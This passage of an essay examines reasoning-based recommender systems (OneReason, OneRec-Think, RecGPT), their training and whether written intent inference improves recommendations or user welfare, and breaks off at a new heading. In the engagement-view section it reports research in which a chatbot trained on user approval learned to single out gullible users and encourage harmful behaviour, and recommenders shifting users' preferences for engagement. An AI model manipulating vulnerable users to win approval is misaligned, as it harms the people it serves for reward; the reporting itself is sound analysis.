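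The log gives only limited help in identifying why someone is shopping, because both kinds of shopper might click on a hooded towel next. A recommender can therefore get better at predicting the next item without getting better at identifying the reason for the choice. The Kuaishou team prefers traces in which one event seems to lead to another, but *OneReason Technical Report* presents this as a rule of thumb for building training data and disclaims any ability to identify real causes from logs.

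### From reading a code to following an interest

The team divides the skills a model needs into four levels, labeled R0 to R3, and trains and tests each one.

The lowest level, perception, is the ability to map a code to its meaning. OneReason trained on 578 billion tokens to learn this, compared with 6 billion for the first stage of OneRec-Think. Some of the data covers the meaning of a code's single tokens and of its first two tokens together, and some covers how the parts make up an item.

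Training the model on captions with more detail than a three-token code can hold would teach it to make up details. The team therefore simplified the captions, replacing exact prices with price bands and shortening "pink top with a brown skirt" to "top with a skirt". The finished model can reason about a baby bath thermometer in a certain price range, but probably not about finer details such as whether it floats.

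Perception is still a weak point. The finished model answered about 66% of multiple-choice questions about items correctly. Its free-form descriptions scored about 37% on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented details.

The next level, derivation, links one item to another. In one training example, a user watches a video about flooring sold by the square meter. According to the trace, someone budgeting for a floor is already picturing the finished room, and so may look at bedding and rugs next. Candidate pairs came from behavior logs, and a language model discarded those without a visible connection, such as two videos that merely share an audience. About 400,000 pairs went into training.

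The third level, evolution, concerns how an interest changes over time. In one example, each of a user's actions narrows or corrects the one before it. The user searches for the iPhone 16, watches a video about phone colors and ways to buy, searches for installment plans with no down payment, and clicks on a nearly new iPhone 15. Four days later, they search for how to inspect a used phone.

A language model extracted up to three such chains per user under strict rules. Two events don't count as a chain if they could swap places and the story would still make sense. A later event has to add something new, such as a budget or a technical term. Routine purchases don't qualify, and neither do guesses about feelings, such as "the user may feel tired". The midnight shopper's snack clicks would not form a chain, because the later clicks add nothing new.

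The fourth level, recommendation, combines the other three to predict what the user will do next.

### The three-part trace

A OneReason trace starts with persona abstraction, which condenses the profile and history into a short description of the user. Interest expansion then lists several things the user might want next, with the evidence for each. In transition inference, the model compares these possibilities and commits to one or two. *OneReason Technical Report* writes the process as

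C = Abstract(profile, history)

Z = Expand(C, history)

z* = the z in Z with the highest s(z | C, history, domain)

Here C is the condensed user, Z is the set of hypotheses, and the domain is the kind of item to recommend, such as a video or an ad. The score s is only conceptual. No separate program calculates it, and the weighing happens in the text of the trace.

The persona is useful when a history seems to belong to more than one person. If an account plays children's cartoons in the morning, cooking videos before dinner and sports late at night, a family may be sharing the phone, and the model should give most weight to whoever is using it now. But personas can introduce stereotypes. In another example, a "middle-aged homemaker" is inferred from videos about home cooking, tidying and helping with homework, though a father who cooks would leave the same record. The model's instructions,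 however, are to treat personas as references and put actual behavior first.

For the second part, the team tested how many hypotheses a trace should list. One, three or five worked better than ten or twenty, probably because long lists contain many weak guesses that distract from the best one.

As with OneRec-Think, the model that wrote the training traces was given the user's next action. Here, however, it had to write as if it hadn't been, and its reasoning could not include the item's name or code. This prevents the most obvious leak, but the answer still determines the direction of the reasoning.

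The instructions can support either item for the midnight shopper. They give extra weight to active searches, which favors the thermometer, and to repeated actions, which favors the snacks. But they also tell the model to discount random consumption, which counts against the snacks. Given the same history, the trace would have to present her late-night habit as decisive if she went on to click on crisps, but dismiss it as noise if she went on to buy a thermometer. After training on many such cases, the model learns which kind of argument usually precedes which kind of click.

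The team's quality checks also judge a trace by what the user did next. One user had written several comments about missing a pet budgerigar and had searched for second-hand parrots and an acrylic birdcage. The user's history also included some ads for local flats. The trace concluded that the user would want videos about keeping parrots, which seems a sensible reading. But the user next interacted with an ad for a cheap flat, so the team used the trace as an example of poor consistency. Other checks catch more obvious errors, such as a trace that listed New Year decorations among a user's purchases when there were none.

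### Training four specialists before one model

Imitating written traces leaves the model dependent on the quality of its teacher, so the team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. For each user, the model writes several traces and generates many item codes from each one. Training favors the attempts that match what the user chose. Generating many codes from each trace saves computation because a trace is long, while a code takes only four tokens, including one that marks the domain.

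Kuaishou recommends short videos, products, ads and live streams. Training a model on all four together generally worked less well than training on each separately, which the team attributes to people's different aims in each and to conflicting learning signals. The team therefore trained four specialist models, then tried two ways of combining them.

The first is rejection sampling. Each specialist generates traces and recommendations, and the team keeps those that led to an item the user chose. It then removes low-quality traces, merges the four collections, and trains one model to imitate them. The first filter checks only the outcome, so the quality filter has to catch traces that misread the user but happen to reach the right item.

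The other method, distillation, has the combined model write its own traces while the relevant specialist scores every token:

advantage = log P(token | specialist) − log P(token | combined model)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the combined model gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist's probability is lower, the advantage is negative and training makes the token less likely. Distillation did better on products and live streams, and rejection sampling did better on videos and ads.

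### The student and Delta Force

*OneReason Technical Report* illustrates the effect of this training with a male student aged 18 to 23. He mostly watches shooter-game live streams and smartphone reviews, and he buys snacks. The next video he watched was about equipment in Delta Force, a recent tactical shooter. Before that, his only contact with the game was clicking on one ad.

The team gave his history to the model twice, once before reinforcement learning and once after rejection sampling. The earlier version described him as a fan of game streams with an interest in phones. It listed three possibilities:

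- more about Peace Elite, the shooter he watches most
- reviews or offers for new phones
- short dramas about revenge

It chose Peace Elite, and its output cited the videos about the game he had recently watched and his tip to a streamer who traded equipment for it. The guess was reasonable but wrong.

The later version began with the fact that 69.57% of the creators he follows make gaming content. It then listed three possibilities. The first was new gameplay or equipment in tactical shooters, since he had clicked on the Delta Force ad and commented on a video about PUBG, another tactical shooter. The others were news about iQOO phones and reviews of spicy snacks. It chose tactical shooters and named Delta Force as the new game that would suit him.

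The Kuaishou team attributes the difference to abstraction. The earlier trace only named games he already watched, while the later one went from those games to the category "tactical shooter" and then to a different game. Abstraction explains part of the difference, since the category gives a reason to think the ad click was more than an accident. But only the later trace cites the ad click, and the ad supplies the name of the game. The user profiles in OneReason's training and test examples already contain figures like the precise percentage in the trace, so that percentage is less impressive than it looks.

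The trace reflects more than what the student wants. The model rules out the snacks partly because it predicts that showing him similar products again so soon would lower the platform's conversion rate, the share of recommendations that lead to a sale or other target action. The decisive evidence is his click on an ad that Kuaishou had chosen to show him, so the platform helped create the interest that the model then inferred.

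### What runs when someone opens the app

Because reasoning traces are slow to write, OneRec-Think writes them offline. The full model writes several for each user and uses each one to generate likely pairs of first and second tokens for a video code, which the system stores. When the user opens the app, an ordinary OneRec model with up-to-date information adds the third token.

Suppose the system stores 40 pairs for a user. Each pair can be completed in 8,192 ways, so the fast model chooses among at most 327,680 codes, many of which don't correspond to a real video. The traces determine this set of codes, and the fast model picks a video from it without reading the traces, so it can't recommend anything outside the set. If an app computed the midnight shopper's pairs in the afternoon, before she searched for a thermometer, the fast model might be unable to recommend one that night.

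OneReason's "fast-slow thinking" system runs in Kuaishou's advertising for local services. In the slow part, a job that runs daily or hourly collects data on users and ads. OneReason predicts the codes each user is most likely to respond to, and the system converts those codes into ads and stores them. When the user arrives, a ranking model scores the stored ads together with fresh candidates from OneRec. If there are no stored ads, OneRec supplies all the candidates.

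The fast part transfers some of OneReason's knowledge to OneRec. The team converts the code of the item OneReason ranks as most likely into a list of numbers, then trains OneRec to match those numbers in an internal "Thinking Token" before generating its answer. Despite its name, the token learns to reproduce only OneReason's conclusion, not the steps that led to it.

Neither the main account of this system nor its appendix mentions a written trace. The deployed model was trained further to predict item codes from a user's history and a written portrait. It generates candidates by producing several options for the first token of a code, then filling in the most probable tokens for the rest. The slow part of the system has enough time to write traces first, so Kuaishou may do this without describing it. But in the published description, the model goes straight from user data to item codes,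 and the three-part trace may be used mainly for training.

In deployment, OneReason contributes candidates and a separate ranker chooses among them, much as on Taobao, instead of one model doing both. The team calls this an engineering compromise and hopes that a smaller version, with about 0.8 billion parameters, could eventually run in real time.

### Written traces and internal steps

Other generative recommenders also reason before choosing, either explicitly, by generating intermediate steps as tokens, or latently, with internal numbers.

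*CogRec* (2026) sets out the explicit approach in a simple formula. Its model can generate an item's code directly from the history H, or generate a route R first:

P(R, item | H) = P(R | H) × P(item | H, R)

In an invented example, the midnight shopper's history gives the intent "late snacks" a probability of 0.6 and "baby bath" 0.3. Crisps have a probability of only 0.05 given the snack intent, because there are so many snacks to choose from, while a thermometer has 0.2 given the bath intent. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.06 for the thermometer and 0.03 for crisps, so the thermometer is the better recommendation. But a system that commits to the likelier intent before it considers any items will choose snacks, and is then very unlikely to recommend the thermometer.

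A mistake in the reasoning can make the recommendation worse than no reasoning would. Zhu (2026), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, addresses this by sampling several reasoning traces for each training example and keeping those that make the real next item more likely. In the case study in *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation*, some traces that described the user correctly still failed to improve the prediction, especially in OneRec-Think.

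Latent designs reason without generating text. According to *OneReason Technical Report*, ReaRec feeds its internal results back into the model several times to refine its representation of the user. *Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) examines how to divide such reasoning steps among the tokens in an item's code. The division could matter because the first token narrows the choice the most, and a mistake there is hard to correct later.

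The latent approach is faster, as RecGPT's switch to ten internal tokens showed. According to *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation*, it is also harder to interpret and control. An engineer can check a written inference such as "new baby in the house" against the user's history, and could change it to see whether the recommendations change, but can't do this with internal numbers. Explicit models can also take instructions in ordinary language. In one demonstration, a user told OneRec-Think that they were feeling low, and the model switched to relaxing videos.

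A comparison on Amazon beauty products can't settle whether written reasoning recommends better than latent reasoning. OneRec-Think's top ten included the item the customer chose next 7.91% of the time, compared with 7.04% for ReaRec. But the shopping histories were too short to support proper reasoning, so Liu and colleagues trained OneRec-Think on hand-built traces made of product categories. A version of OneRec-Think without reasoning still beat ReaRec, at 7.35%, so some of the lead must come from connecting codes to words.

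Other companies combine the approaches differently. *OneReason Technical Report* describes OxygenREC, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, as closer to RecGPT, in that slower reasoning produces instructions suited to the user's situation and a downstream model follows them. OnePiece, from the shopping platform Shopee, adds blocks of latent reasoning to a conventional multi-stage recommender.

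## Three views of what intent inference does for users

RecGPT, OneRec-Think and OneReason show that a model can infer what a person is looking for. There are three main views on whether this benefits the person. The service view is that inferring intent helps a platform serve people's reflective interests better than predicting clicks does. The engagement view is that it gives a system built to maximize engagement a better model of its users. The deflationary view is that the reasoning adds little, and the new systems' gains come from other parts of their design.

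The RecGPT team holds the service view of its own system. Most of the theory behind the first two views predates reasoning recommenders or concerns other kinds of software, so it applies to these recommenders only by extension.

### The service view

The RecGPT team's case starts from a flaw in training recommenders to fit users' logs. If Taobao never shows the midnight shopper a hooded towel, she can't click on one, and the model has no evidence from the log to support showing her one tomorrow. Meanwhile, every snack offer she clicks on makes the model rate the next one higher. *RecGPT Technical Report* attributes both filter bubbles and the Matthew effect to this loop. In a filter bubble, people see an ever narrower range of things. In the Matthew effect, popular products get most of the exposure and so become more popular still.

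A language model has knowledge that isn't in the log. Its training text covers what people do with newborns, so it can connect a baby bath thermometer with a hooded towel even if no Taobao customer has ever bought both. Inferring a user's motive can therefore lead the system to products that past clicks would not. In a live test in June 2025, the product categories people clicked on were 6.96% more diverse with RecGPT than without it, which fits the team's claim about filter bubbles.

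The team also values readable intermediate steps, because staff can correct the interests and the tags separately.

*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* states the most ambitious aim, to "faithfully understand and serve what every user truly needs". The best theoretical case for looking beyond clicks comes from *The Inversion Problem* (2023), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, three of whom also described the party guest and the potato chips. Their argument is about machine learning on human behavior in general, not language-model recommenders specifically.

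In one thought experiment, a pantry learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. It always keeps milk in stock, and it sometimes orders a new food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces these with large bags and then orders more of them, so the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry's maker promised that it would learn the owner's preferences, but it is only good at predicting what the owner will eat.

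Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state that the data doesn't record, so someone has to infer that state from behavior. Sonar involves a similar inference, which needs physics to convert an echo's return time into a distance, given the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring a mental state from behavior instead needs a psychological account of how wants turn into actions.

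More data can't replace that account. A thousand nights of snack clicks would make the next click easy to predict, but they wouldn't show whether the shopper regrets clicking.

The paper's main real-world example is an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts by friends of their own race and of another race about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same bias. Kleinberg et al. put this down to how people behave in the two settings. People think before adding a friend, but they scroll through a feed almost automatically, and the feed learned from that hurried behavior and reproduced it. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias.

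People also explore less than would be good for them, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. This gives a psychological cause for the narrowing that the RecGPT team complains about. A recommender that only matched the variety in someone's history would still offer too little. In a short comment, *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that the algorithms are accurate and that the problem is treating biased choices as preferences.

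RecGPT and OneReason already do some of what Kleinberg et al. recommend. One recommendation is to compare quick, automatic acts with deliberate ones and rely more on the deliberate ones. RecGPT's filter does something similar when it drops ordinary clicks and keeps purchases and searches. Another recommendation is to consider several motives for the same behavior, as OneReason does when it lists several hypotheses.

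But deliberate acts are still biased, though less so. Kleinberg et al. therefore also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, learning how their answers relate to their behavior, and using that relationship to infer what similar people want. Such a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer regrets. Search engines already make a simpler correction of this kind. Eye-tracking studies measured how much people favor results near the top of the page, and ranking algorithms now adjust for that bias.

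In RecGPT, evaluators who read a shopper's record, rather than shoppers themselves, decide whether an inferred interest is correct, so the theory supports the team's aim better than its method. Adding more objectives doesn't solve this problem. The exposure formula in RecGPT's second version counts expected revenue from both clicks and purchases, so the system predicts two kinds of behavior, but it still doesn't measure what shoppers would endorse.

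Kleinberg et al. also raise the strongest objection to the service view. They point out that if a platform only wants engagement, predicting engagement is the right task and no inversion problem arises. RecGPT-V3 infers personas, tags and codes to predict the next item a person will interact with. An accurate account of the person's motives would help with that prediction even if they will regret buying the item.

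The RecGPT team argues that everyone's interests coincide because satisfied people come back, merchants sell more and the platform earns more. The pantry's maker also has an incentive to satisfy owners, since it wants them to buy another one. Interests probably do coincide for bath thermometers, but this is less clear for the crisps.

### The engagement view

Suppose the midnight shopper has a 10% chance of clicking on a thermometer at any hour. An older model predicts an 8% chance that she will click on a snack offer, which is her average over the whole day, so it always puts the thermometer first. A newer model infers that she snacks when she is tired. It predicts a 15% chance for snack offers at night and 1% in the morning, so it puts the snack first at night.

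The newer model's predictions are better at both times of day, and the platform gets more clicks. The shopper also gains if she is content with her snacks, but if she regrets them, the better model has made her evenings worse. The engagement view generalizes from such cases that a better model of the user helps the platform pursue the same target more effectively, including where that target differs from what is good for the user. This can happen even if nobody has bad intentions and the model has no errors.

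In this example, the shopper's preferences stay fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when recommendations can change them. It focuses on reinforcement learning aimed at long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them strongly engage more. A system rewarded for total engagement can therefore earn more reward by shifting people toward those preferences, and the usual metrics would not count the shift against it.

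The researchers tested this on simulated users, because they could see a simulated user's true preferences. Each preference was a direction on a circle. The engagement from an item was

engagement = u · x

where u stands for the user's current preference and x for the item, so a closer match brings more engagement. At each step, the recommender offered a selection and the user picked an item, with better matches more likely. The user's preference then moved. In the rule for that movement, adapted from an economic model, people drift toward preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy but also hold on to the ones they have.

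All users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so engagement was easier to obtain there.

They then compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximized engagement at the current step, with a long-sighted one, which maximized it over the whole sequence. They scored the items users picked by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The last is a rough stand-in for how users would have changed anyway. The researchers also trained a second long-sighted recommender to do well on all three scores.

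| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one and drove users' preferences toward a single region of the circle. The items users picked were worth about nothing by the standard of their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Training on all three scores largely prevented this shift but reduced the long-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but a company that values 1% gains might consider it large.

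The experiment shows that the incentive can produce this behavior, but not how common it is. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system that plans for the long term would act on the incentive. None of their recommenders used a language model or described anyone's intent in words. The connection to RecGPT and OneReason is an inference, based on the idea that a system that models people more accurately should be better at finding the preferences that increase its reward.

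The same experiment also gives a reason to build better user models. The researchers trained a model to estimate preferences from past selections and choices, the kind of data a real platform has, and used it to simulate users while training new recommenders. Whether these recommenders harmed or protected users depended on the training objective. A recommender trained for engagement alone had a combined score of 3.36 on users' true preferences, while one trained on all three scores reached 15.52, close to the 16.05 it could get by training on the original users.

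Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, later tested a related danger in chatbots by training a language model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users described problems such as a temptation to abuse drugs. Some users, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave positive feedback when it encouraged them.

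Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is the closest match to the concern behind the engagement view, because the chatbot used an accurate inference about each person to get approval. The harm would barely show in an average over all users. When the researchers let the trained models reason in writing, the reasoning tended to justify the behavior that training had rewarded. But the users were also language models, and the researchers argue only that some small groups of real people might plausibly give such feedback.

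The evidence on real people comes from ordinary feeds. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). In all, 4,965 users completed the study. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12. Their party allegiance and life satisfaction did not change measurably.

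Moving people off the algorithm had no comparable effect on their views, perhaps partly because people keep following accounts the algorithm led them to. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which tested only switching the algorithm off, also found no effect on attitudes.

A deployed recommender can change what people think, and the change can last. But Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm promoted conservative content, which could explain the shift even without an incentive to make users easier to engage.

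*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides evidence of a feedback loop on a real platform. In a large randomized experiment, a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good changed people's behavior. The recommender learned from this and adjusted their feeds, and the effect on engagement outlasted the campaign.

Defenders of recommenders can reply that influence is not the same as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticizes counting any significant change in preferences as manipulation, and notes that it is hard to show that a change was harmful. A person who takes up running because an app kept showing her running shoes has changed her preferences, but she may be glad she did.

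How a system learns also matters. OneReason's reinforcement learning compares the model's predictions with choices people have already made, so it can't directly reward the model for changing anyone's mind. The incentive in the simulation arises when a system learns from people's continuing responses to its own recommendations. In 2025, the RecGPT team planned to move toward this by using live feedback for reinforcement learning, with engagement and conversion among the goals. A system without the incentive can still shift preferences as a side effect, as the short-sighted recommender did.

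### Intent as something to sell

Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn extend the engagement view in "Beware the Intention Economy" (December 2024), arguing that inferred intent could become a commodity. In an intention economy, advertisers would bid to influence what a person is about to want, whereas in today's attention economy they pay for the chance to be noticed, now or later.

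The Conversable Economist blog post *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025), which quotes the paper at length, describes an assistant that offers to book a cinema ticket because the user mentioned feeling overworked. An advertiser's bid could have prompted the offer, and a language model could tailor the wording to the user's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery. A University of Cambridge announcement quotes Chaudhary as saying that persistent intentions will be especially profitable to classify and target.

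The memory in RecGPT-V3 contains dated, readable summaries of lasting patterns, which an intention economy could use as raw material. Kuaishou already uses OneReason to choose advertisements for local services. In both cases, the company uses the inference to choose what appears in its own app, whereas an intention economy would also let outsiders bid for it.

Chaudhary and Penn write mainly about conversational assistants. Their evidence from the industry is suggestive at best, and they themselves call the intention economy "more aspiration than reality". In 2023, OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention. Nvidia's chief executive has talked about using language models to figure out intention and desire. Apple's tools for connecting apps to Siri can predict what someone may do next, but that could just mean suggesting the right app at the right time.

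The economist who writes Conversable Economist is only partly persuaded that this is new, since Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described in 1957 how businesses manipulate people's desires. Chaudhary and Penn argue that language models can also influence what people want to want. That would be more serious than better-targeted advertising because it would affect the reflective interests that recommenders are meant to serve under the service view.

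Unlike in older advertising, a single system can now both choose the product and persuade the user to buy it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) observes that in a shopping conversation, the model that answers a question also selects which products to highlight and how to present them, while appearing impartial. The model could also help people put vague wishes into words and warn them about misleading claims.

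RecGPT attaches short captions to products in the feed. One caption for the woman in Hangzhou read, "Temperature control for mom's peace of mind". RecGPT used its inference that she has a young child to help find products for her and then to help sell them.

### The deflationary view

Both views usually assume that the inferred intent affects what people see. Several technical papers support parts of a third view, that it hardly does, though they study accuracy and cost rather than users' welfare.

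A recommender built on a language model could make better recommendations than its predecessors even if the sentence "she may have a new baby" had no influence on them. Any of three other differences could produce the improvement. The model has learned from a huge amount of text, so it starts with knowledge about products and people. Its semantic IDs place similar items close together. And if it writes a reasoning trace, it gets extra computation. A transformer does a limited amount of work for each token, so writing several hundred tokens before the answer gives it more steps to refine its prediction, whatever the tokens mean.

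*Why Thinking Hurts* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. It tested OpenOneRec, another Kuaishou model that combines item codes with language. The model substantially outperformed conventional recommenders, which the paper attributes to large-scale pre-training, but switching on its reasoning often made it less accurate.

In a related result, the Kuaishou team found that training OneReason on reasoning traces improved its recommendations in several domains, even when it answered without writing a trace first. *OneReason Technical Report* does not establish why. The traces may have taught the model to reason internally or to represent people's histories more compactly.

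*Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of improvement without any stated intent. The team, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, added a small module that repeatedly refines a language model's internal state during training. They scored the state after each pass on how well it predicted the first token of the right item's code, without training the model to infer why a person might want the item. The method improved accuracy on all three datasets. The finished model keeps its accuracy without the module, so it needs neither a written trace nor latent reasoning steps when making recommendations.

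A system can also produce its stated reasons after the decision. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a successor to Taobao's phone model, includes a prompt for explaining search queries predicted after a purchase. The prompt gives a language model a query and instructs it to list evidence and candidate intents, then explain why the final query should match the one supplied. Its output must note any weak or conflicting evidence. Such an explanation could be accurate, but it played no part in choosing the query. A model later trained on these explanations might still make real use of them.

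Some evidence suggests that reasoning does improve recommendations. *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025) tested a language-model recommender with and without its reasoning chain. The model ranked the right item first 19.2% of the time with the chain and 17.2% without it on Amazon electronics, and 36.6% and 27.8% on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. For electronics, removing information about users' interactions lowered the score more than removing the chain did, to 7.2%. In *Why Thinking Hurts*, a corrected form of reasoning did better than no reasoning, and OneReason's finished thinking mode also beat its non-thinking mode.

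These results count against the claim that reasoning never helps. They are weaker evidence that the stated intent itself helps, because removing a reasoning chain removes both its content and the computation used to produce it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the trace the same length and change its description of the user.

If the deflationary view is right, it weakens the service view more than the engagement view. The service view depends on the system identifying a person's motives and acting on them, whereas better predictions from any source would help a platform pursue engagement. The effect on the intention economy argument would be intermediate, since a readable profile could be valuable to advertisers even if it barely changed the platform's own recommendations.

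### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. **Does the reasoning change what the system recommends?** The deflationary view predicts that altering the stated intent would make little difference. The service view can't afford that result.
2. **What is the reasoning trained to maximize?** If training rewards only the next click or purchase, an accurate inference may still serve the platform's target over the user's interests.
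3. **Can a system infer reflective interests from behavior?** The service view depends on a way to tell enjoyed snacks from regretted ones. Kleinberg et al. doubt that behavior alone is enough.
4. **What have live tests measured?** More clicks and sales are compatible with all three views. Evidence that people were better off would favor the service view.
5. **What can users see, correct and state?** A shopper who can read "new baby" in her profile and change it to "present for a colleague" doesn't have to rely on the system's guess, provided that the correction affects her recommendations.

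## Whether the reasoning changes what is recommended

Suppose a recommender writes that the midnight shopper "searched for a bath thermometer, so there may be a new baby at home", and then recommends a thermometer. Writing that sentence may have made the recommendation more accurate, and it may have caused the model to choose the thermometer over crisps. The guess about the baby may also be true. The service view depends on all three claims, but each needs separate evidence, because a guess can improve a prediction despite being false, or be true without affecting the prediction.

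### Accuracy with and without a trace

The simplest test is to run the same model in thinking mode, where it writes a reasoning trace before choosing items, and in non-thinking mode, where it chooses items directly. *OneReason Technical Report* reports that neither OneRec-Think nor OpenOneRec gained significantly from thinking.

Other researchers found similar or worse results. In *CogRec*, OneRec-Think was less accurate on the Sports dataset when it reasoned in words than when it didn't reason. *Why Thinking Hurts* compared OpenOneRec's accuracy on Kuaishou data with and without a reasoning trace. Without a trace, the larger model's top ten included 3.93% of the ads that users went on to click, compared with 2.08% with a trace. For products, the figure fell from 3.78% to 2.61%. It hardly changed for videos, where the model often failed to write a trace. The paper's abstract puts the loss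 at up to 25%, but the fall for ads is 47%.

OneReason reversed this pattern, but only late in training. The table shows Pass@64, the share of test users for whom at least one of 64 generated items matched one they later chose. "Choosing" here means a strong signal, such as watching a video for unusually long or sending a streamer a first gift.

| Domain | Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | Supervised fine-tuning, with trace | Training on successful traces, no trace | Training on successful traces, with trace |
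|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 1.33% | 0.71% | 2.08% | 2.41% |
| Products | 3.94% | 2.18% | 5.20% | 5.47% |
| Ads | 15.73% | 9.16% | 17.56% | 17.78% |
| Live streams | 18.05% | 16.43% | 21.01% | 21.10% |

After supervised fine-tuning, writing a reasoning trace lowered the model's accuracy in every domain and nearly halved it for videos. After further training with reinforcement learning and on traces that had led to correct predictions, writing a trace raised accuracy in every domain.

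The gains are small outside videos. The live-stream test had 8,083 users, so a gap of 0.09 percentage points is about seven users and could easily be due to chance. The gap for videos is about 34 of 10,285 users.

The later training also improved the model when it wrote no trace, by 0.75 points for videos and 2.96 points for live streams. These gains are larger than the ones from writing a trace.

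Pre-training made an even bigger difference. The Kuaishou team trained an existing recommender, LC-Rec, once from an ordinary Qwen model and once from OneReason's pre-trained model, which had already learned what the item codes mean. This training used only recommendation and captioning tasks. The Qwen version scored 0.22% on videos and 0.06% on products, and the OneReason version scored 1.49% and 3.95%. The second pair of scores matches OneReason's non-thinking mode after supervised fine-tuning, although LC-Rec had no training on reasoning traces.

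The advantage of thinking also depends on how the team combined its four specialist models. When it used distillation instead of training on successful traces, the non-thinking mode found 4.34% of the products users chose, the best product result in that comparison, while the thinking mode found 4.11%. The specialist trained only on products also did better without thinking (4.25% versus 3.87%). The team suspects that the distilled model learns faulty reasoning because distillation doesn't filter out unsuccessful traces.

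### Learning from traces without writing them

To measure what OneReason learns from reasoning traces in its training data, the Kuaishou team trained two versions on 250 million tokens each. One version's data had 100,000 examples with only the answer, while the other's had 50,000 of those and 40,000 with a trace before the answer. Both versions then recommended items without writing anything first.

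The version that had seen traces had a higher Pass@64 than the other version in three domains: videos (1.95% against 1.64%), products (4.86% against 4.38%), and live streams (20.32% against 18.12%). It did slightly worse on ads, at 15.84% against 16.08%.

For products and live streams, these gains are larger than those the finished model gets from writing a trace, though the two were measured at different stages of training. More traces weren't always better, and most domains did best with a mixture.

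This result complicates Alibaba's main evidence that reasoning helps. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* adds one training stage at a time and measures HR@30, here the rate at which the top 30 predictions match the product category of something the user clicked. A match means the right category, not necessarily the right product. The scores were:

- 0.3050 for the model with item codes but no reasoning
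- 0.3508 after fine-tuning on written traces from DeepSeek-V3.2
- 0.3462 with latent tokens in place of the written trace
- 0.3693 after reinforcement learning

The gain from 0.3050 to 0.3508 combines the effect of writing a reasoning trace with that of extra training on the task, because the model without reasoning was not fine-tuned. A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the same users and tags with the traces removed. The comparison also lacks a model trained with reinforcement learning but without reasoning.

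In one comparison, Alibaba's researchers kept the training the same and switched on the built-in reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-14B, which raised HR@30 only from 0.2276 to 0.2347. Training the same model on item codes and shopping data raised it to 0.3050. Leaving general text out of that training lowered it to 0.2250, so general knowledge and familiarity with the catalog seem to matter more than the reasoning step.

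Replacing a written trace with ten latent tokens also causes only a small loss, which shows that the system doesn't need readable text when it recommends. The tokens might still carry the trace's content in compressed form.

### How much a trace changes one prediction

Accuracy tables count only whether an item made the list. The Kuaishou team also measured how a trace shifts the probability of the right item, using the likelihood gain:

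gain = log P(target | history, trace) − log P(target | history)

The target is the item the user chose next. Suppose the midnight shopper next chose a thermometer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 from her history alone. If a trace about a possible new baby raises that to 0.05, the gain is log 0.05 − log 0.02, or about 0.92. If a trace about late-night snacking instead lowers the probability to 0.01, the gain is about −0.69.

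After supervised fine-tuning, OneReason's average gain was negative in all four domains, so its traces moved it away from the right answer. After training on successful traces, the average was positive in all four. This fits the accuracy results and suggests that traces help a little with ads and live streams, even where the shift is too small to bring many more correct items into the top 64.

The team then cut each trace into segments and measured the target's probability after each one. The probability generally rose as the model read more of the trace, both before and after the later training. The team takes this as evidence that the traces are more than after-the-fact explanations.

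This is compatible with the negative gains after supervised fine-tuning because the two measurements use different baselines. Suppose the model gives the thermometer a probability of 0.04 in non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, it gives 0.01 with an empty trace and 0.03 with the full trace. The trace triples the probability within thinking mode, but the result is still lower than in non-thinking mode. Part of the rise could come from an unusually low starting point, since a model that has learned to write before answering may do badly with an empty trace.

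The finished model came close to its highest probability after only a few segments, so much of the remaining text may be justification for a choice the model has largely made. In the student's trace, for example, Delta Force appears in the list of possibilities, and the last part gives reasons for choosing it.

### Why a trace can make predictions worse

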